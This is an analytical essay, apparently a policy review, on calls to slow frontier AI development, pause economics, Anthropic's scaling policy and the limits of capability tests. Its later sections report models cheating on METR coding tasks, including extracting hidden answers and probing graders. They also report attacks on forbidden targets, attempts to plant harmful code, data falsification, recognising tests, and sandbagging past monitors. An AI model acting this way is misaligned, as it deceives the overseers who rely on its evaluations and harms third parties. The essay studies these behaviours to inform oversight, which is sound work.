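The paper compares today's calls for more evidence with older ones from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. It prints a passage from the Lofgren letter beside statements by a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and by Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. Readers are invited to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but this proves little. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more proof were resisting existing evidence. Nobody had comparable evidence of mass casualties from AI in 2024,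 so asking for more evidence then could be reasonable rather than a delaying tactic.

Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. They think the opposite about process regulation, because it produces the missing evidence and costs companies relatively little.

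They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, assessing risks independently, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 in full and five in part. The United States had only one in full, a government institute for AI. California and New York have since passed the laws described earlier.

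The paper by Casper and colleagues gives only limited support to the case for slowing down. It gives a good answer to anyone who says that governments should do nothing until they have proof of harm. But an order to stop training more capable models is substantive regulation, which the paper allows governments to postpone when understanding is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor would also accept many of the paper's measures. Someone who wants to slow development needs a further argument that waiting would do more good than harm.

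### A choice between going ahead and waiting

A simple two-period model gives that argument. Suppose a technology yields a benefit b in each period people use it. It is dangerous with probability p, and if it is dangerous, using it causes an irreversible loss L. People can go ahead now, or wait one period and then decide. Waiting gives up b, but if the technology is dangerous, people discover this during the wait with probability q and then abandon it.

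Going ahead now is worth 2b − pL on average. Waiting has two possible outcomes. With probability pq, people discover the danger in time and earn nothing. Otherwise they go ahead in the second period and earn b, although a danger they failed to discover may still cause the loss. The average value of waiting is therefore:

(1 − pq)b − p(1 − q)L

Comparing the two values shows that waiting is better when:

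pqL > b(1 + pq)

The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents. The right side is the benefit people give up, which is b in the first period and another b in the second if they discover the danger and abandon the technology.

Let b be 1, p be 1% and q be 50%.

| Irreversible loss L | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.995 − 0.1 = 0.895 | Go ahead |
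| 1,000 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 0.995 − 5 = −4.005 | Wait |

The choice changes when L is 201. Below that, the danger is too small to justify giving up a period's benefit. If people learn nothing by waiting, q is zero, which makes the left side of the condition zero, and waiting is never the better choice. They would lose the first period's benefit and then face the same danger.

This kind of reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who wrote about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Because building on wild land can be postponed but not undone, people who expect to learn more about what the land is worth have a reason to leave it alone for now, even if building looks slightly better on today's estimates.

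The answer depends heavily on p. At Irving's 50%, with the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better once the loss exceeds 5. At one in 10,000, the loss would have to exceed 20,001. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has a sound basis for choosing between those probabilities, and the model includes no basis for doing so.

When L is 1,000, waiting is better than going ahead but still loses 4.005 on average. A permanent ban would lose nothing, so in this example it is better than a short wait. A temporary wait does better if the technology has a long and valuable future. Suppose the technology would be worth 20 after the first period instead of 1. Going ahead is then worth 11 (21 − 10), waiting is worth 14.9 (19.9 − 5), and a ban is still worth nothing. The case for a pause is therefore strongest for people who expect both a serious danger and very large benefits later on.

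Amodei changed his mind about slowing down mostly because of q. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because nobody could have learned much from it. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them to prevent future misbehaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two, if spent on making AI behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

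The main reply is that people learn about AI mostly by using it. If Wildavsky is right about how people discover faults, they learn little from a model that stays in the laboratory, and q is close to zero. A small, closely watched release might then be better than waiting, since people would get some of the benefit and learn more. This works unless a small release could itself start the disaster, or the model behaves well until it has many users.

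A slowdown would not entirely stop people from learning through use. 80,000 Hours point out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Researchers could keep studying these models, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. But they would be learning about today's models, and the danger may lie in the next ones. Amodei's comparison with bacteria could apply again in a few years if the models of 2026 turn out to have had too little in common with their successors.

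Even when waiting reveals nothing about the danger, it can help by giving researchers time to remove it. Suppose they succeed with probability s, and people go ahead in the second period whether or not they do. Waiting is then better when psL is greater than b. With p at 1%, s at 50%, L at 1,000 and b at 1, psL is 5, so waiting is still better. This matters for Irving's argument because if a pause would not settle the disagreements about AI, it would have to make AI safer in some other way to be worthwhile.

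The whole calculation assumes that nobody else goes ahead during the wait, which is far from certain in a competitive industry.

### Who has to show that the risk is acceptable

When people cannot agree on p, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Supporters of slowing down place it on the developer, because a catastrophe would also kill people who never used AI or agreed to the risk. Starr found that people tolerate far less risk when others impose it on them, which fits this view.

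Governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of whether their products are safe, as Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observe in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable and enforce the rules. AI companies have often done all of this themselves. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the full threshold. Google had chosen the threshold, and it would also judge whether a model crossed it and decide what to do next. Newman and colleagues call this arrangement "chilling". They want people from government, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and they want companies' plans to include refusing to release a model.

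The burden can be impossible to meet if it is too strict. Buhl and colleagues' limit on the chance of a catastrophe, for example, is one in ten million per year. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a model's risk is below that limit, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe. Since no developer can produce this record, developers have to rely on tests and argument, and somebody has to decide when the argument is good enough. If that person demands certainty, the rule becomes the "trial without error" that Wildavsky attacked.

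People who want to slow development also impose a risk on others. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and patients waiting for a treatment today never agreed to a delay. But a delay can end, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence from those who may cause a permanent loss than from those who want a delay. The people calling for a delay should at least explain what it is for and how long it might last.

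### What the recent appeals ask for

In the second half of 2026, many prominent people in AI called for slower development. They asked for quite different things, though newspapers often reported their statements as one movement.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about AI that automates AI research. According to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the letter asks the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that would let people deliberately slow such research. Fist and Khan are unsure how serious the danger is, but they want the government to start on measures that would have few downsides if the fears prove exaggerated. Someone who thinks AI is currently developing at the right speed could agree with them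 and sign the letter, since it does not call for a slowdown now.

Amodei went further in September and asked companies to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. He said that slowing down did not mean halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants companies to do with the extra time, including operating more carefully, studying what happens inside models and testing them for longer.

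In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the reason about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that leaves some countries out, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause that bound everyone would be desirable. If Amodei said yes, he and people like Irving would mainly disagree about whether governments can arrange one, and if he said no, they would disagree about how dangerous powerful AI is.

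In an essay published on 3 October, Irving asks for a pause now. Christiano is a little more tentative. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. He believes that building AI as fast and easily as possible would carry a roughly even chance of a takeover, and that the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says that no model or set of comparable cases supports any particular number.

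Others want a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of waiting for "another warning shot". In November, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress to both pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

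The companies' support for slowing down has made some people suspicious. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) suggests that company leaders may want relief from an expensive race, a comfortable cartel or a way to prevent outside regulation. The article still supports a slowdown, arguing that it is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its head proposed slowing everyone down. Self-interested people can still be right about a danger, so suspicion about their motives is a better reason to keep companies from setting the terms of a slowdown than to reject one.

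### What would end a slowdown

Slowing down means continuing development at a lower speed. A conditional pause stops some of the work until a specified condition is met. A ban stops it with no plan to resume. All three require somebody to set some kind of limit, which may be awkward for people who favour slowing down because nobody can name a safe level.

| What lets development continue | Example | What somebody still has to decide |
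|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build the next | What to do if the safety work is unfinished |
| New institutions are working | The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) | How reliable they must be |
| The model meets a safety standard | Amodei's proposed power for regulators to block training | How safe is safe enough |
| The company is satisfied | Anthropic's delay to its next model | Whether outsiders should trust its judgement |
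| Nothing, short of repealing the law | Miotti's ban | Which systems count as superintelligent |

A fixed period is the easiest condition to check. Amodei's proposed law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model much more capable than earlier ones to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait would give human researchers time to examine the model. But no one could tell from the elapsed time alone whether they had finished or what they had found. The proposal deals with this by letting the responsible agency extend the wait, but the agency would then need another test for when to end it.

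The Korea Times article proposes using a slowdown to establish independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, shared monitoring of incidents with a plan for crises, and ways to detect secret development. Christiano similarly wants slower development until people can slow down sharply when it matters. Governments can work towards these conditions without first agreeing on a safe level of capability. For example, inspectors can test whether they can find a hidden training run.

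A slowdown still requires deciding how reliably inspectors must catch secret training runs. If they catch 90% of them and five groups each attempt one, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes undetected (1 − 0.9⁵). If they catch 99%, the chance falls to about 5%. Which figure is acceptable depends on how much harm a secret model could do, so the original problem of acceptable risk remains, though it is smaller.

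A condition on the model itself is closest to the advance thresholds described earlier. Mynavi News reports that Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training or release if a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching protections, which is an if-then commitment with the force of law. The views overlap here, and someone who wants to slow down may differ only in thinking that companies have already reached that level without the protections. The condition works only if regulators receive reliable evidence, and thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a determined company could not game.

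Leaving the decision to the company is the weakest arrangement. One example is Anthropic's voluntary delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei says the company would extend if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but Anthropic would still make the decision.

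Irving expects experts to reach agreement too late, so a government could not sensibly promise to end his pause when they agree. It would need a condition that people who still disagree about AI could check together, such as working inspections or an agreed set of safeguards.

A ban on superintelligence avoids the question of when to resume development, but it needs a test that separates a superintelligent system from one that is only very good at mathematics, programming and persuasion. If the ban applies only to systems that are better than people at everything, it may take effect after the danger has arrived. To prevent this, legislators would have to set the threshold at a lower level of capability, before anyone had built the system they were worried about.

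## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

If a safeguard, pause or ban depends on a capability threshold, somebody has to be able to tell when a model has reached it. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tested new models against thresholds they had written themselves. OpenAI's results were fairly clear for hacking, but Anthropic's left it unsure about biological weapons. Companies also test how a model tends to behave, but these tests are less informative if the model can recognise them.

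### Anthropic's doubts about biology

Anthropic's framework of if-then commitments is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the policy linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

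Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without establishing that any model had crossed the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an October 2024 revision required the company to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the threshold. By May 2025 it could no longer make a good enough case for biology, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The 2024 revision also removed a fixed sixfold margin between current models and the threshold, because the company wasn't confident how large the margin should be.

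Nine months later, Anthropic still didn't know whether its models had crossed the threshold. When it announced the third version of the policy on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

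A quick test can rule out danger from weak models without confirming danger from strong ones. Suppose an exam has 100 questions about laboratory work, and anyone able to guide a novice through that work would score at least 80. A model that scores 40 is probably not much help to a novice. A model that scores 95 might be, but it might also fail to notice that the novice is holding the equipment wrongly or that his cells are dying. Once every new model scores 95, the exam no longer helps a company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

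### What Anthropic changed

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic indicated that it would pause training and release | It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Future models | Safeguards specified for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards specified for the next level only |
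| Theft by governments' hackers | Anthropic would protect sufficiently capable models against it | Anthropic recommends such protection to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | A threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher, and a promise to explain how Anthropic had made the risk acceptable | A higher threshold only, at two years of progress in one year, and the explanation is a recommendation |
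| Publication | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic did not weaken its existing ASL-3 safeguards. In its Risk Reports, it must also cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Ambiguous tests were only one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

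The old policy could also have distorted the tests. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic had declared a higher threshold crossed, it would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare one crossed. Koessler and colleagues hoped that setting thresholds in advance would prevent this kind of motivated reasoning.

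Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause is hard to ignore, whereas a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and justifies the release anyway would attract less attention. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. It must get an outside review only if a model reaches the new threshold for AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report.

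Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let its promise to pause appear more binding than it was. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to leave a promise in place that it would not carry out.

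The ambiguous biology tests are a weak reason for dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic had already dealt with an unclear result by applying the safeguards anyway, and it says the cost was reasonable. It gave up its commitments about more capable models, where it expected the safeguards to be far more expensive. Better tests would have made the old policy easier to follow but would not have removed the competition that made Anthropic unwilling to pause alone.

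### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

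The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four participants with AI and five without it completed them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

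Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. But the AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

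At the bottom of that range, people with AI succeed about a quarter less often than people without it, and at the top, more than two and a half times as often. A regulator who had set a danger threshold at a doubling of success could not tell from this trial whether the models had crossed it.

The trial doesn't show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

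The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The models were soon out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available in August 2025, during the trial, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

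But the trial doesn't show that the models were dangerous either. The range includes the possibility that they made no difference. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models had outscored human experts on written tests of virology, so the trial is good evidence that such tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner.

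A larger trial would narrow the range. Hong and colleagues would have needed roughly 600 people, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial that size would be expensive, and if it took longer to run, the models it tested would be even further behind the latest ones by the time the results came out. Researchers can reduce the delay by studying separate steps, as Hong and colleagues partly did, but then they have to infer how much a model would help with the whole job.

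### Three measurements of the same model

Programming tests are much faster than laboratory trials, but a model can cheat on them. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

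GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its draft answers that revealed how METR would check them.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on the other four. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%. If the tester leaves out the four tasks, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. If the tester counts cheating as success, the rate is 80%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the way the tester treats cheating can greatly change the measured horizon.

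| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a rule had required stronger safeguards above 30 hours, the usual method would have put the model below the threshold and the other two above it. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

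The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who needs working software should count it as failure, because a stolen answer is useless to him. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control should pay more attention to the cheating, since a model that can break into the hidden parts of a test might be able to break into other things. Leaving out the cheating is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks it most needed.

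METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement was reasonable, but the planned measurement had not settled the question, and outsiders cannot check all of the evidence METR used instead.

METR's independence was also limited. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

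### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI had better evidence when it classified GPT-6 Astra, the model that came after GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of tests and the opinions of experts. It stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI still described its evidence as "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

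Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a strongly defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on an existing test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it wrote a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both strongly defended. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that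 Astra had reached the Critical level.

A working attack on software is much stronger evidence than a high exam score, because another expert can run it and the people who maintain the software can confirm the flaw. It also shows that the model has the ability, whereas a failed attempt may only show that the tester gave the model poor instructions or too little time. Biology has no equivalent test, because nobody can safely find out whether a model's advice would lead to a working weapon.

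OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the first condition mentions "many" strongly defended systems and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. The announcement gave details of expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. A stricter reader could have waited for more examples, though it would have been strange to treat a model that had just broken out of a well-protected browser as harmless.

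OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, but restricted its hacking abilities. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

To decide whether the release was safe enough, OpenAI had to test the safeguards as well as the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). The risk in real use is lower, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult prompts and has other safeguards besides the model's refusals. But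 a tester can learn little from a high refusal rate about the risk from a persistent attacker without also knowing how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody stops him.

### When a model recognises a test

A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Similarly, a speed camera correctly measures the speed of a driver who slows down on seeing it, but the result is a poor guide to how fast that driver goes elsewhere.

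In the simplest case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

observed rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests the model recognises)

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. If it recognises none of them as tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If it recognises 950, only the other 50 are informative, and the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%. If it recognises all of them, the tester learns nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

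Training may teach a model to behave well in situations that look like tests, even if the model isn't scheming. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may act recklessly if it thinks the situation is only a simulation. In tests of ability, a model could hide a skill by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to do this, could avoid detection by the company's monitors.

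OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its behaviour is closer to what the company intends. One piece of evidence is a test that OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and included an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of tests at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI had reported 56% two days earlier, and its release page gives 48%. All three sources report that Astra never attacked the target.

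OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary coding work at OpenAI.

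Outside testers gave Astra a less reassuring assessment, according to the system card. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had only three days to test a near-final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

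The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it tried to slip harmful code into software that other people would use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 2 of 500 runs.

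The institute's results have the same weakness as OpenAI's. Astra often considered whether the situation was simulated and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the situation was simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. The institute did not know whether Astra behaved this way and was running further experiments. It added that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real security incidents, so a model that believes a target is fake may be wrong.

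The 9.6% and the 50.6% come from different kinds of test. OpenAI replayed real work, while Apollo used six scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. More realistic tests are therefore a sensible response. OpenAI checked the realism of its replays by having another model pick the real version from a pair. That model picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart.

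Even when tests are realistic, these figures include only the suspicions that Astra wrote down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Testers who rely on that reasoning may therefore miss some cases in which Astra recognises a test.

METR had anticipated this problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating reassuring in one respect, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaves less in most of OpenAI's tests. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained it better, but the tests alone cannot rule out that it learned to avoid detection. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to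 the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Acting on doubt

A company can act before it resolves these doubts by deciding in advance to apply safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this for biology in May 2025, and OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 before it was sure about Astra.

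A company often has good enough reason to add safeguards even when it is unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has the ability. They are worth the money if the chance that it does is above 2%, so a company that waited until it was 95% sure would usually be waiting too long.

Such a rule can also be precise. In the earlier example, the three ways of counting cheating put GPT-5.6 Sol on different sides of a 30-hour threshold. A rule could require safeguards unless the upper end of the 95% interval is below 30 hours. Even the method that gives the lowest estimate has an upper end of 40 hours, so the safeguards would apply however METR counted. If the biology threshold were a doubling of success, the same rule would have required safeguards for the models in the laboratory trial, where the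 upper end was 2.62 times. Anterola and colleagues' proposed threshold for cyberattacks uses the lower end of the interval, so a company can go ahead while the evidence is unclear.

A rule based on the upper end also gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly, since a larger test usually narrows the interval. But it may also apply to safe models, and in biology it could soon apply to every new frontier model, because easy tests no longer rule out danger and better ones are slow. The safeguards would then in effect be permanent, which might be sensible if they are cheap, but the rule would no longer distinguish one model from another. The rule also doesn't help with a model that hides its abilities, because the whole interval would then be too low.

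An uncertain test result also does little to persuade other people to make sacrifices. Suppose that halting the whole industry for a year would cost $300 billion and prevent $1 trillion of harm if the danger is real. The halt is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real is above 30%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should support the $20 million safeguards but oppose the halt. Rivals and governments may also suspect that a company exaggerates its doubts to make its product seem powerful, and they can't see most of its evidence. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for a "weak external case".

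OpenAI was in a similar position on 7 August, when it could offer outsiders little more than its own opinion that Astra might be dangerous. By 1 September it was reporting two previously unknown flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who could check them for themselves.

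## Whether specific harms can be predicted and caught early

People can also look for danger by watching what happens once a model is in use, without relying on tests of the model. Going ahead and dealing with harms as they appear only works if people can spot those harms quickly. This is easiest when someone has predicted the harm and knows where to look. By late 2026, people had enough evidence on two predicted harms, a shortage of jobs for young workers and AI agents acting without permission, to judge how well they had caught them.

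### How to watch for a harm

Suppose officials fear that AI will help criminals lock schools out of their own computers and demand payment. A monitoring plan has five steps:

1. Name the harm and the path to it. Criminals use a model to write convincing emails, a member of staff gives away a password, and the school loses its computers.
2. Choose an indicator. The officials count the schools that criminals lock out each month.
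3. Measure a baseline. Before the new models spread, the count averages 20 a month.
4. Set the level that triggers action. The officials choose 30 a month.
5. Name who acts and how. At 30, the education ministry sends security staff to the schools most at risk, and AI companies tighten their checks on new customers.

The officials have to measure the baseline early, because nobody can go back later and count attacks that schools never recorded.

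The trigger is also a threshold, but it limits harm instead of capability. If schools improve their defences or a company restricts access to its model, the count falls, and nobody has to recalculate how capable a model should be allowed to be. But somebody still has to decide that 30 schools a month is too many, which is the same kind of value judgement as choosing a limit on risk. Some schools also have to be harmed before anyone acts. That may be tolerable for locked computers, but not for an engineered pandemic, where officials would need a much earlier indicator, such as suspicious orders for genetic material.

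Monthly counts also vary by chance. The table assumes that attacks happen independently of each other and compares three possible triggers.

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm in a month when the average is still 20 | Chance of an alarm in a month when the average has risen to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 schools | 16% | 84% |
| 30 schools | 2% | 52% |
| 35 schools | 0.2% | 20% |

With a trigger of 30, the officials have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and about a 50% chance of missing a real rise in its first month. They could sensibly use two triggers, a low one for a response that causes little disruption, such as a warning to every school, and a high one for a more disruptive response, such as withdrawing a model from sale.

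### Where the information comes from

A public record such as the AI Incident Database could supply these counts. But it relies on news reports, so incidents can be added late, and the totals may rise just because journalists have become more interested in AI.

AI companies know more about misuse of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish occasional reports on customers they have caught misusing them. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Such reports can describe how criminals work in detail that a newspaper rarely has. But each company chooses which cases to publish and sees only what happens on its own servers. Nobody keeps such records of what a criminal does with an open-weight model on his own computer. If a company bans twice as many criminals as the year before, outsiders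 can't tell whether crime has doubled or the company has become better at finding it.

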